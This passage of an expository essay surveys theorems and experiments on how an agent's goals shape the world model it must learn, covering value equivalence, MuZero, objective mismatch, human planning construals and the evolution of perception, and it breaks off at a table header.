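The robots' final goals don't appear in this inequality. If *p* is 0.5, *n* is 51 and δ is 0.1, then ε is about 0.105, and the recovered probabilities differ by at most 0.21. This bound is an inference from the theorem, and it is loose. A direct calculation with these values and 25 attempts shows that each robot must switch at 12 or 13, so the recovered probabilities are 0.48 or 0.52 and differ by at most 0.04.

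The bound is much weaker for rare events. If *p* is 0.01, ε is about 0.021, which is twice the probability. Richens and colleagues note that an agent may not need to learn some unlikely transitions at all. In the either-or test with 25 attempts, an agent should bet on the event never happening if it puts the chance on each attempt below about 2.7 per cent. One robot could treat an event with a 1 per cent chance as impossible while another put the chance at 2.5 per cent, and both would make the same choices.

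Preferences can still affect what an agent models. A rare flood may be the most important thing in the dyke keeper's world model and absent from someone else's, even if both agents are competent at ordinary tasks. An agent would have to know more about the flood if some of its goals depended on it, even if the best policy would reach those goals only once in a hundred tries, because the failure rate is measured relative to the best achievable result.

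The assumption that both robots meet the standard is demanding. It requires the violinist's robot to be good at growing tomatoes on request, even though the violinist will never ask it to. Most agents don't serve every goal, so whether the conclusion applies to them depends on whether something else could make them learn the same things.

### One goal in many environments

An agent with a single goal faces nearly as much variety as an agent with many goals if its environment keeps changing. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied an agent with one fixed utility function in a world of variables connected by cause and effect, such as cloud cover that affects frost, which in turn affects a gardener's tomatoes. The environment changes through local interventions, which fix a variable at some value or alter it by a rule that ignores the other variables.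 An intervention can also hide some of the agent's observations, and several can occur at random with known probabilities. The agent knows which change occurred but gets no practice in the new conditions.

Suppose the gardener's choices are optimal after every change. As before, the gardener loses 2 units by covering the plants and 10 if frost kills them, so covering is worthwhile when the chance of frost is above 20 per cent. An experimenter hides the sky and announces that tonight there will be an artificial frost with probability *β* and natural clouds otherwise. If the gardener starts covering the plants when *β* passes one-ninth, the chance of frost on a cloudy night must be 10 per cent, because

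1/9 + (8/9) × 0.1 = 0.2.

The experimenter then makes the sky clear with probability *α* and cloudy otherwise. If the gardener starts covering when *α* passes one-quarter, the chance of frost on a clear night must be 50 per cent, because

(1/4) × 0.5 + (3/4) × 0.1 = 0.2.

Richens and Everitt show that enough questions like these reveal the whole causal network and all its probabilities. If the agent is slightly short of optimal, the errors in these probabilities grow in proportion to its regret, and weak causal links may be impossible to detect.

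They describe the result as a causal model of the process that generates the data, but the theorem for optimal agents covers only the variables that affect the agent's utility, directly or through other variables. It also holds only for "almost all" decision tasks, a condition that excludes finely balanced cases. For instance, a variable might affect how widely an outcome varies but not its average, and an agent that maximises the average would never need to respond to it.

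The knowledge two agents must share therefore depends on which causes their utilities have in common. If clouds affect both rain and frost, both neighbours must know how often it is cloudy. The gardener must also know how clouds affect frost, and the violinist how they affect rain, but neither needs to know both. Someone who has bet that the gardener's tomatoes will die has the opposite preference from the gardener, but the same things influence both utilities, so if they both cope with every change, their recovered models must be the same.

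The theorem excludes tasks in which the agent's action changes the variables that determine its utility. The gardener's task qualifies because covering the plants protects them without affecting the frost, but operating a dyke gate that changes the river's level might not qualify. Richens and Everitt expect that they could remove this restriction. A more serious limitation is the range of changes the agent must handle, which includes interventions on variables it can't observe. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

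Coping with new environments takes more knowledge than coping with new goals. Richens and colleagues point out that transition probabilities don't determine how two variables affect each other within a single step. Suppose the thermometer reading and the ground temperature always fall together. Two agents could agree on every transition and still disagree about whether warming the thermometer by hand would save the tomatoes. As long as neither agent can warm it, the disagreement won't affect how well either reaches its goals.

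### From many goals to one

An agent with one goal in one unchanging environment can manage with much less knowledge. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) measures how much an optimal policy for a single reward, which depends on the state and adds up over time, reveals about the environment to an observer who initially considers every set of transition probabilities equally likely. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 5²⁰ policies that give one action for each state. Swapping the effects of different actions turns a world where one policy is optimal into a world where another is, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of worlds. Learning which policy is optimal therefore provides 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits, of information about the environment.

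A world of that size has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so 46 bits is a small part of a full model. Harwood and colleagues get the same number for every reward that isn't constant across states, but two agents with different rewards may have the same amount of information about different things. Harwood and colleagues also object that the either-or goals in the 2025 theorem are unnatural, which seems fair, since few agents ever need a gate to open at most 14 times in 25 attempts.

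A single final goal can still require broad knowledge if the agent has to reach many sub-goals. A paperclip maker needs wire, electricity and transport, and has to stop people from switching it off. A violin maker also needs electricity and transport. The proof of the 2025 theorem recovers each transition from goals about that transition, so it also works for one part of the world at a time. If both makers are good at sufficiently varied tasks that involve transport, their recovered models of transport must be close, even if only one knows how to bend wire. This is again an inference from the proof, as Richens and colleagues don't apply it to agents with a single final goal.

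How close the models must be depends on the choices that the sub-goals force. If an agent can send a lorry either over a mountain pass or by a slower road that works 70 per cent of the time, its choice reveals only whether the pass works more than 70 per cent of the time. Nayebi (2026) proves a general version of this in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. Bets on whether an event will happen can't distinguish an agent that gives it a 60 per cent chance from one that gives it 90 per cent, because both should bet that it will. But if an agent chooses correctly between the event and each of ten alternatives, with success rates of 5, 15, 25 per cent and so on up to 95, its choices determine the event's probability to within 5 percentage points.

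When circumstances keep changing, a single final goal can therefore require an agent to know as much as many goals would. The paperclip maker will compare the pass with many alternatives over time if roads close and prices change. If the alternative is always the same road, it needs to make only one comparison, and a rough model will work as well as an exact one.

The argument fails for narrow tasks because they never require most of these comparisons. In the four-place corridor, an agent that wants to reach the right end can always step right without knowing how long the corridor is. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. It will cool the room it is meant to warm, and the colder the room gets, the longer it will run the air conditioner. The thermostat worked before only because its surroundings never changed.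 An agent can also avoid a sub-goal by paying someone else to handle it. A paperclip maker that buys its wire has to know the price but doesn't need to know metallurgy.

Nayebi argues that no theorem can show that an agent must draw distinctions its goals never test. When the goals do test a distinction, an agent that ignores it does badly. Suppose an agent's memory treats two histories alike, although the sluice gate is at least 75 per cent likely to open after one and at most 25 per cent likely to open after the other. The agent must bet the same way after both, so its average success rate is at least a third below the best achievable rate.

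He also proves that two agents with very low regret on the same tests will group histories the same way, up to a change of labels, if neither draws unnecessary distinctions. More varied tests leave less room for agents to differ, much as adding policies and value functions shrinks the set of value-equivalent models towards the true one. The theorem doesn't cover the dyke keeper and the grower because they face different tests, one on floods and the other on frost. Agents with spare memory may also differ in what they remember beyond the minimum.

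Nayebi's results require only low average regret on the tests and allow agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state of the world. The 2025 theorem, by contrast, requires the agent to meet a standard on every goal used in its proof. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends that theorem to agents with the same two limitations and shows that it holds for less general agents. These extensions make the result more relevant to real agents, which rarely see everything, but they still require competence at a varied set of tasks.

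### Recovering a model and using one

These theorems concern the model that an observer can work out from an agent's policy, which may not be the model the agent uses. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that a policy encodes a model, and that the agent may not use it to plan. Levine similarly notes that the 2024 theorem leaves open whether the agent represents the causal model internally.

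An agent could look up its answer to every goal in a table compiled by someone else. For the sluice, the table would contain "lamp" for values of *k* from 0 to 14 and "bell" from 15 upwards. An observer would recover the probability of 0.6 from the agent's choices, although the agent never calculates a probability or predicts what the gate will do.

An agent with limited memory could not plausibly store a table of answers for every goal. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 100 state-action pairs, and a sub-goal can be any set of them. That gives 2¹⁰⁰ possible sub-goals, before counting goals that combine several in sequence. To serve all these goals, the agent must calculate its answers from something far more compact, and the transition probabilities are an obvious candidate. An agent with only a few dozen routine goals may need less memory for a table than for a model.

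The difference would show if someone oiled the gate so that it opened on 90 per cent of attempts. An agent that plans with a model could correct all its choices by changing one number, while the other agent would have to replace every affected entry in its table. Nearly identical models can therefore be recovered from two agents even if they predict by different methods, or if only one of them predicts at all. So even where the theorems apply, they don't refute the original commenter's claim about methods.

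An observer can also underestimate what an agent knows. An agent with an excellent model may plan so badly that it fails at most of its goals, and its choices would then reveal little about the model. Richens and colleagues accept that examining the agent's internals might reveal more in such a case.

Both recovery methods also require the observer to know what the agent is trying to achieve. Otherwise, as Levine notes, many combinations of model and goal could explain the same behaviour, as in the umbrella example. He adds that the 2024 method assumes the observer can get unlimited exact answers about the agent's policy, and he lists as an open problem how many experiments would be enough if each showed only one action. Both requirements make it harder to use these methods to forecast the behaviour of an unfamiliar AI system.

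Richens and colleagues describe a variant that comes closer to recovering an agent's beliefs. It assumes that the agent has a model, which may be wrong, and makes nearly the best choices according to it. The same procedure then recovers that model, with the same bound on the error. But the argument about two agents no longer works, because neither agent's model has to be accurate. If one robot wrongly believes that the sluice gate always opens and the other wrongly believes that it never does, both can act consistently on their beliefs, even though one gives the gate a probability of 1 of opening and the other gives it 0.

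## Experiments with trained planning agents

Some artificial agents keep their world model in a separate component, so researchers can examine it directly instead of inferring it from the agent's choices. Most of these agents use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. Reward is a number that the designers attach to each step, and it serves as the agent's utility. A model-based agent also learns to predict the results of its actions. It tries out possible actions in its model, carries out the one that looks best, and adds the real result to its training data.

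Designers traditionally score a world model during training by maximum likelihood, which picks the model that gives the recorded results the highest probability. This score doesn't depend on the reward. The alternative is to score the model by how well it supports the agent's planning, which lets the agent's preferences influence what the model learns.

### Right about values, wrong about the world

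A value function *v* gives the total future reward that an agent expects from each state. For a policy π, the Bellman update improves a rough value function by looking one step ahead:

(T_π v)(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)].

Here *a* is the action that π takes in state *s*, *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Repeating the update converges to the correct value function for π from any initial estimate.

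*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) calls two models value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if both models give the same Bellman update for every policy and value function in those sets. The probabilities of the next states affect this update only through the average value of the next state, *v(s′)*, so a model can have the wrong probabilities and still give the right update.

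Suppose an action leads to one of three states, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One agent values the first state at 10 and the others at 0. A second agent values only the third state, also at 10. Each agent can use a false model and still calculate the action's value correctly.

| Model | Probabilities | Value to the first agent | Value to the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 5 | 2 |
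| First agent's model | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Second agent's model | 0.8, 0, 0.2 | 8 | 2 |

If the agents swapped models, both could make bad choices. The second agent would give up an action worth 2 to it for a guaranteed payment of 1. The first would turn down a guaranteed payment of 6 for an action worth 5 to it.

Only the true probabilities are consistent with both agents' values. The first agent's value of 5 fixes the probability of the first state at 0.5, and the second agent's value of 2 fixes that of the third at 0.2, which leaves 0.3 for the second.

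The true model would work for both agents, but more data wouldn't force them to agree on a model. Even if both had the same record of 1,000 attempts, split 500, 300 and 200 between the three states, each agent's false model would still give that agent exactly the right value.

### How quickly the freedom disappears

A real planner uses many value functions, because each policy it considers has its own. Grimm and colleagues calculated how much freedom this leaves in choosing a model. A world with 10 states and 4 actions has 40 state-action pairs. Each pair has ten next-state probabilities that must sum to one, so nine can vary freely, and the model starts with 360 free dimensions.

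For |S| states, |A| actions, *m* independent policies and *k* independent value functions, the models that are value equivalent to the truth have at most

|S| (|S||A| − mk)

dimensions. Four policies are enough to cover all four actions, for instance if each always takes a different one. The bound is then 400 − 40k. With one value function it is still 360, and each further independent value function lowers it by 40. With ten, only the true model is left.

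The bound is slightly loose because it ignores the constraint that the probabilities add up to one. With that constraint, a single value function that varies between states already leaves at most 320 dimensions.

A new value function adds a requirement on the model only if it is independent of the earlier ones. A model that gives the right updates for two value functions also gives the right updates for any weighted sum of them. In the three-state example, an agent that values the first state at 10 and the third at 20 adds no requirement to those of the first two agents. Agents with different rewards may therefore need the same model if their value functions are weighted sums of the same few functions.

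### Models with limited capacity

An agent that can't represent the true model has to use a false one, which may do harm. Grimm and colleagues give an example with three states, in which the agent earns a reward of 1 whenever it enters the first state. From the second and third states, every action leads to the first. In the first state, the agent chooses between actions *a* and *b*. Its model must always give the first and third states the same probability of coming next.

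| | Next state after *a* | Next state after *b* |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Trained for value | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |

The agent should choose *a*, which is more likely than *b* to keep it in the first state. The maximum-likelihood model puts this chance at 0.3 for *a* and 0.4 for *b*, so the agent chooses *b*. The value-trained model can't reach the true figure of 0.6 for *a*, but it gets as close as the restriction allows, which is close enough for the agent to choose *a*.

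We can add a second agent that earns 1 for entering the second state instead. It should also choose *a*, which takes it there 40 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for *b*. The maximum-likelihood model leads this agent to choose *a*, while the first agent's model would lead it to choose *b*. No permitted model leads both agents to prefer *a*. In these models, raising the chance of the second state always lowers the chance of the first, so the first agent needs a model in which *a* leads to the second state less often than *b* does, and the second agent needs the reverse.

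Grimm and colleagues used three simple tasks to test whether training for value helps in practice. In Four Rooms, an agent moves through a building of 68 squares towards a reward in one corner, and goes in a random wrong direction one time in ten. In Catch, it slides a paddle to intercept a falling ball. In cart-pole, it pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole.

For each task, the researchers recorded a million steps of random behaviour. They fitted one model to predict the next state as accurately as possible and another to give the right value updates. Both models learned the rewards in the same way. They then planned with each model and tested the resulting policy in the real task. To limit the models' capacity in the first two tasks, they made every prediction pass through a small number of intermediate categories. In cart-pole, they placed a similar limit on the layers of a neural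 network.

The value-trained models led to better policies in every comparison in the main paper, and the advantage was especially large when capacity was tightest. Both kinds of model learned from the same data, so the difference must come from the training objective.

Some of these tests gave the value-trained models the true value functions of randomly chosen policies, which a real agent wouldn't know. But the advantage remained when the experimenters used only functions the agent itself could represent, including randomly generated neural networks in cart-pole. The experiments are good evidence that an agent with limited capacity gains from a model built for its own purposes, but they don't compare agents that pursue different rewards.

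### Many models for one reward

The 2020 theory requires a model to get every individual update right. In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) require only that the model give the correct final value function for each policy. Many false models can meet this standard even when it covers every possible policy. Grimm and colleagues proved that planning perfectly in any of these models produces a policy that is also optimal in the real environment.

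One model of Four Rooms allows diagonal moves, which the actual environment doesn't. The errors cancel out, so every policy has the same value in the model and the environment. Features that never affect reward, such as a moving background, can also behave in any way in a model.

Another experiment trained groups of 120 models on the same version of Four Rooms, with random starting points. When every update had to be right, the models ended up close together. When values were checked only after many updates, the models spread out, and they spread furthest under the proper standard. All these models were trained for the same reward, so a difference between two trained models is weak evidence that preferences caused it, unless it is larger than the difference between models that share a reward.

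This freedom in choosing a model depends on having only one reward. If the reward moved to another room, the diagonal moves might no longer balance out. Suppose a model had to give the right value for every policy with the reward placed in each square in turn. A policy's value would be the expected number of times it enters the rewarded square, with later visits discounted. Together, these values determine every transition probability, so only the true model would meet this requirement. This follows from the definitions and agrees with the theorem that agents able to reach many goals must encode an accurate model.

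### MuZero

The best-known system of this kind is DeepMind's MuZero, which matched its predecessor AlphaZero's superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi and also learned to play Atari video games. Unlike AlphaZero, which plans with the actual rules of the game, MuZero has to learn its own model. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes how MuZero works.

1. A neural network turns the current board or screen into a latent state, a list of numbers that only the program uses.
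2. For any action, a second network predicts the next latent state and the immediate reward.
3. A third network estimates the value of a latent state and suggests promising actions. These suggestions are the policy prior.
4. A tree search uses the three networks to try out many sequences of actions, and MuZero usually plays the move that the search has explored most.

During training, MuZero runs its model forward along a recorded game and compares its predicted rewards with the real ones, its suggested actions with the results of the search, and its predicted values with the rewards that followed plus an estimate of later ones. No part of the training loss requires the latent states to describe the board or screen. Training therefore favors latent states that track the ball in a video game, but doesn't directly favor tracking the clouds behind it.

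In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm and colleagues show that reducing a simplified version of MuZero's training loss also limits a form of value error for MuZero's current policy. But their guarantee of optimal planning requires the model to give the right values for every deterministic policy, because any policy left out might be the best one. They therefore stored some of MuZero's earlier policies and trained the model to get the values of those right too. Across 57 Atari games, this gave a small but significant improvement in the median score.

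He and colleagues tested how well MuZero's model predicts the value of other policies. They trained 30 agents each on cart-pole and a simulated moon landing, and 20 on the video game Breakout. The models predicted the value of the agent's own behaviour almost perfectly over very short horizons, but their errors grew with each further step. The model therefore wasn't fully value equivalent even for the policy that had supplied its data.

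The model was less accurate for unfamiliar behaviour. He et al. ranked sequences of four or eight actions by how likely the agent was to take them, and the model predicted the value of less likely sequences less accurately. They also saved copies of each agent during training and used the model from one stage to evaluate the policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In cart-pole and the moon-landing task, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because the test there covered only five steps.

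These errors limit what the agent can discover by planning. He and colleagues ran the search without the policy prior or the learned value estimates, so that it depended on the model alone. In cart-pole, it did much worse than the same search with the true rules, and in the other two tasks it failed completely. The policy prior normally hides this weakness by steering the search towards actions whose outcomes the model predicts well.

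Every copy of an agent had the same reward, so preferences can't explain why the early and late models differed. The policy had changed, which altered both the agent's data and the values the model had to predict. Two agents with different rewards would also follow different policies, so we should expect their models to be accurate about different actions, although He and colleagues didn't test this.

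Designers can make a MuZero-style model less dependent on reward by changing its training. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) adds a penalty for errors in predicting the raw state, so the model can keep track of features that don't affect the reward.

### Better prediction without better control

Training a model for accuracy has the opposite weakness, because some of the training can go into details that don't help the agent. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) studied agents whose models learn to predict the next state while their planners try to maximise reward. They compared accuracy and reward for 1,000 models of cart-pole and 2,400 models of half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. Agents with more accurate models tended to earn more reward when accuracy was measured on recordings of expert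 behaviour, but accuracy showed no clear relation to reward when it was measured across the whole range of possible states.

They also searched for a model that would predict well but control badly. They started with a cart-pole model that earned a reward of 176 (an expert earns a little over 179). They adjusted only the last layer of its network, about 1 per cent of its parameters, to reduce the reward without lowering the likelihood the model assigned to the test data. The likelihood rose slightly, but the reward fell to 98 because a small error at one critical moment spoiled the plan.

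One remedy is to give more weight to accuracy near the best path. This helped Lambert and colleagues' agents when data was scarce, but the designers had to know the best path in advance. A model trained only on states very close to that path did badly because it was no help once the cart strayed. So even an agent with one narrow goal needs a model that covers some of the states it tries to avoid.

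*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) studies the same problem under tighter control, using a small grid in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six matter for the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six don't, such as the position of a wandering object. The experimenters took a perfect simulator and added chosen amounts of noise to each group.

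Two of these models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. The first had noise only in the irrelevant numbers, and the agent reached the goal in 97 per cent of attempts, as often as with the perfect simulator. The second had most of its error in the relevant numbers, and success fell to 37 per cent. Across 55 models, the rank correlation between total error and success was only −0.25. For error in the relevant numbers it was −0.84. (A correlation of −1 would mean that lower error always went with higher success.)

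Small errors did no harm, even in the relevant numbers, because the planner rounded positions to the nearest square. The seven models that had learned from data, without added noise, could have a low average error and still be consistently wrong about rare events that decided the outcome. The dyke keeper faces the same risk with a model that is accurate on every ordinary morning.

Wang and colleagues also changed the task while keeping the world the same. In the first task, a colour that stays fixed throughout each attempt is irrelevant. In the second, it determines which of two goals gives the reward and which is a trap. Noise in the colour is therefore harmless in the first task but affects information the agent needs in the second. They report that models with the same total error can rank in the opposite order on the two tasks. This nearly demonstrates that different preferences favour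 different models. However, because the experimenters placed most of the errors by hand, the result shows which model an agent ought to prefer but not which one it would learn.

An agent must also find out which variables matter. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate this from a learned model, as a designer without access to the true rules would have to, but they report a negative result. Judging a model without a better one to compare it with is similarly difficult.

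### Training objective or data?

An agent's preferences can affect its trained model through the training objective or the training data. Sharing records can remove a difference caused by the data, as it did for the violinist and the gardener at the two doors. But if the agents' objectives penalize different errors, their models may still differ after they share records, as in the three-state example.

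The experiments each vary a different part of the process.

| Experiment | What varied | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Grimm and colleagues (2020) | Training objective | Data, reward and limits on capacity |
| Lambert and colleagues, on cart-pole | Training data | Objective and type of network |
| He and colleagues | Policy, and with it the data and values | Reward |
| Wang and colleagues, two matched models | Which variables contained errors | Total error, task and planner |

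The second row shows another test by Lambert and colleagues, which isolates the effect of training data. They trained some networks on states from the full range and others only on states an agent had visited while trying to balance the pole. Both groups learned to predict the next state by maximum likelihood. As training continued, the networks trained only on the agent's attempts became increasingly inaccurate on the rest of the range. The training objective did not depend on the agent's goal, but the goal still shaped the model by determining which states the agent visited.

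Both effects therefore occur, at least in small tasks. Their relative size is unknown because none of these experiments trains agents on different rewards in the same environment and then compares the models they learn. A limited search found no experiment that does.

An experiment could separate the effect of the training objective from that of the data by first giving agents with different rewards the same recorded data. If their world models differed more than those of agents with the same reward, the extra difference would come from the objective. If the agents instead collected their own data and used a neutral objective, any extra difference would come from the data. An experiment in which each agent explores for itself and trains for its own values, as MuZero does, couldn't separate the two effects.

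### General-purpose models

Many researchers now want one world model to serve many tasks. Zhu (2026) argues in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that an agent should learn reusable knowledge about objects, physical dynamics and the results of actions instead of a separate model for every task. In Zhu's mathematical framework, the probability of the next state depends on the current state, the action and the environment, while the task affects only the reward and the policy. Two agents in the same kitchen could then share a model even if one has to cook and the other clean.

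*World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) defends the same approach on the ground that there are many tasks but only one world, with one set of physical laws. This is a good reason to expect agents' models to share those laws, but a weaker reason to expect the models to be identical, because no agent can represent everything the laws govern. Zhu accepts that a model need not capture every aspect of its environment, and that the useful level of detail depends on the model's purpose.

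One way to keep the world model general is to put the preferences in a separate component. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) does this in an agent built on a language model. The world model learns what an action changes, and a critic learns how much the change helps with the task. In ScienceWorld, a text-based environment, using the critic's values raised agreement with real outcomes from 55 to 62 per cent for one group of comparisons between actions. The tests covered only one fairly small language model and two text environments, so they don't show how well the separation works at larger scale.

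The separation also makes the model more stable. When the agent's policy improves, the same state can become more valuable because the agent can do more from there. In principle, only the critic has to change. A model trained purely for value has to change with each new value estimate. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) describes one such training loss, which is zero exactly for the models that are value equivalent for the agent's current value estimate, so a model that was good enough for one estimate may not be for the next.

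Other recent designs make the model depend on preferences again, because predicting everything is wasteful. *Model What Matters* (2026) trains language agents to predict only parts of what they will observe next, with the agent's decisions guiding which parts. An agent that books flights might then learn to predict fares and seat availability, while one that designs advertisements would need to predict the advertisements on the page instead.

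*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reviews text-based world models whose training rewards range from matching the next observation word for word to leading the agent to the same decision as the real observation would. A model that predicts a shop's web page correctly except for one digit of the price would score well on most measures of word matching, but the agent might buy the wrong item. Scoring by decisions avoids this problem but ties the model to a particular agent.

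For robots and other agents that act in physical space, *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that common scores for the visual quality of predicted video repeat the objective mismatch. A realistic video can still show the wrong result of an action. The paper proposes that anyone who claims a model is accurate should state the policies, value functions and outcomes for which it is accurate. By this standard, a model can be called general-purpose only for a declared range of uses.

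Success at tasks isn't a reliable sign that an agent has learned a better world model. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examined language agents trained with rewards for predicting their next observation. These agents solved a wider range of tasks within 64 attempts, but so did agents whose rewards contained no information about the environment. On VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks that involve images, training with random rewards increased the number of tasks solved within 64 attempts by 14.3 per cent relative to the original model. The trained agents considered more possible actions and repeated themselves less, which could explain some of the improvement even if they learned nothing new about the world.

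## Experiments with people and simulations of evolved perception

Researchers can inspect a trained agent's world model directly, but they have to infer a person's by testing what the person noticed or remembered while planning. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) uses such tests to find out whether people simplify a task in the way that best serves their goal.

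They call a simplified model of a task a construal. For example, someone planning to pull a coffee table across a living room might think about how the table will slide but forget the couch behind them. The construal has the same states, actions and utilities as the full task, so the ontology stays fixed. It leaves out some causes and effects. The person plans as if these didn't exist, and the plan works unless they back into the couch.

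The value of a construal *c* is

U(π_c) − |c|,

where π_c is the best plan according to *c*, U(π_c) is the utility of following that plan in the real task, and |c| is the number of causes that *c* includes. This is the selection rule for limited reasoners, with a cost of one unit for each cause.

### Planning a route through a maze

The participants moved a dot through mazes on a computer screen. Each maze had 11 by 11 squares, a cross of black walls in the middle and seven blue obstacles. The model subtracts one unit for each step and one for each obstacle in the construal, so an obstacle is worth including only if leaving it out would add more than one step on average. Two people with different goals in the same maze should therefore often include different obstacles. For example, if one obstacle blocks the way to the north exit and another blocks the way to the east exit, someone heading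 north needs to consider only the first.

In the first experiment, 161 people solved 12 mazes. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The model gave each obstacle a probability of being in the construal. When this probability was one standard deviation higher, awareness was 0.13 higher on average.

People may not be good judges of their own awareness, so Ho and colleagues also tested memory. They designed four mazes in which some obstacles affected the best plan but were far from the best path. The obstacles vanished when the dot first moved, so participants had to plan in advance. They then saw two obstacles and said which had been in the maze. An increase of one standard deviation in the model's prediction nearly doubled the odds of a correct answer. In another version, each obstacle stayed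 hidden until the participant moved the mouse over it. The same increase roughly doubled the odds that the participant looked at an obstacle at all.

People might remember these obstacles for reasons unrelated to planning. The researchers showed the same mazes to new participants for the same length of time, but asked them only to watch for a red dot. Another group followed breadcrumbs along the original participants' routes. Both groups then answered the same questions as the planners. After accounting for these groups' answers, the model still predicted what the planners remembered. Its coefficient fell only from 0.65 to 0.58 for correct answers, but from 0.104 to 0.039 for confidence, so seeing the maze and moving through it may explain much of how sure people felt.

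Someone who mentally tries out many routes will also notice the obstacles in the way, even without simplifying the maze first. Ho and colleagues therefore compared a version of their model in which people can revise the construal as they plan with ten other predictors, including two route-search methods and several measures of distance. The construal model contributed most to the statistical fit for seven of the nine measures of attention and memory. An obstacle's distance from the path was a better predictor of the other two, which were the awareness ratings in the first two experiments. Removing this distance from the analysis of the first experiment worsened a standard measure of fit by 1,080 points, compared with 499 for removing the construal model.

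The results support the idea that people plan with models suited to the task, but they don't isolate the effect of preferences. The start, the goal and the obstacles all changed between trials, and everyone had the same reason to reach the goal quickly. A cleaner test would keep the obstacles in place and move only the goal. If people then remembered different obstacles, the layout couldn't explain the change.

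It is also unclear how people find a good construal, a question Ho and colleagues leave to future research. Their program tried all 128 combinations of seven obstacles in the full maze, which would take a person far more effort than planning with every obstacle. People may instead have learned from experience which obstacles tend to matter.

All the participants had human eyes and a human working memory, so the experiments can't show that other agents would simplify in the same way. The formula contains nothing specific to people, but under it an agent has a reason to simplify only if considering extra causes takes more effort. If a machine could plan around seven obstacles as easily as around one, it would have no reason to leave any out.

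### Perception tuned to one goal

The participants could see the whole maze and then ignore parts of it, but an animal's senses may discard information before the animal can plan. Evolution favors accurate senses only if accuracy helps the animal survive and reproduce.

In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues imagine organisms that take turns choosing territories. Each territory has some amount of a resource, such as water, but an organism can perceive only a few categories, such as four colours. A fitness function gives the payoff from each amount. The payoff is often highest for a middling amount, because too little or too much water can kill an organism.

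They compare two strategies. An organism using the "truth" strategy works out the most probable amount of water behind each colour, then picks the colour whose most probable amount has the highest payoff. An organism using the "fitness-only" strategy averages the payoffs of all the amounts each colour could indicate, weighted by how probable each amount is, then picks the colour with the highest average.

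Suppose red indicates a 40 per cent chance of an amount worth 10 points and a 30 per cent chance of each of two amounts worth nothing. Blue indicates a 40 per cent chance of an amount worth 6 points and a 30 per cent chance of each of two amounts worth 5. The truth strategy compares the values of the most likely amounts, 10 and 6, and picks red. But red is worth 4 points on average and blue 5.4, so the fitness-only strategy picks blue.

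According to its abstract, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* proves that the fitness-only strategy does consistently better, and that its advantage grows with the number of possible percepts. The paper concludes that natural selection doesn't favour accurate perception.

This conclusion seems too strong, at least for the two strategies as defined. Both use the same colours and the same Bayesian probabilities, and the fitness-only organism needs accurate probabilities to calculate its averages. The truth strategy does badly because it discards its uncertainty before deciding. The fitness-only strategy maximises expected utility, as Savage's ideal agent would. The comparison shows that deciding from a best guess works worse than deciding from a full set of probabilities, but it doesn't show that an organism gains from having false ones.

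Simulations in which percepts evolve are better evidence that selection can favour inaccurate perception. In *Does Evolution Favor True Perceptions?*, Hoffman, Singh and Mark discuss evolutionary games and genetic algorithms in which perception tuned to fitness can drive accurate perception to extinction. Such a genetic algorithm starts with agents that each have a random rule for assigning percepts to resources. The agents forage, and those with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce. Their offspring combine the rules of two parents, with occasional mutations. After many generations, the most common rules are those that led to good choices.

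### Perception that serves several goals

*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) explains this result with the example of a frog whose eggs do best in moderately salty pools. If the frog can perceive only a few categories, it should perceive very fresh and very salty water as the same, because they are equally bad for its eggs.

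Suppose there are eight equally common levels of salt, from 1 (freshest) to 8 (saltiest). Their values for laying eggs are 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1, in that order. A frog whose perception is tuned to laying eggs can group level 1 with 8, 2 with 7, 3 with 6, and 4 with 5. With just these four percepts, it chooses between two random pools as well as a frog that perceives all eight levels.

But the frog also has to eat, and Berke and colleagues suppose that the most nutritious fly larvae live in fresh water. If a pool's food value falls steadily from 8 at the freshest level to 1 at the saltiest, each of the egg-tuned frog's percepts corresponds to an average food value of 4.5, so the frog can only pick a feeding pool at random. A frog whose four percepts group neighbouring levels does much better. The average payoffs from choosing between two random pools are as follows.

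| The frog's percepts | Laying eggs | Finding food |
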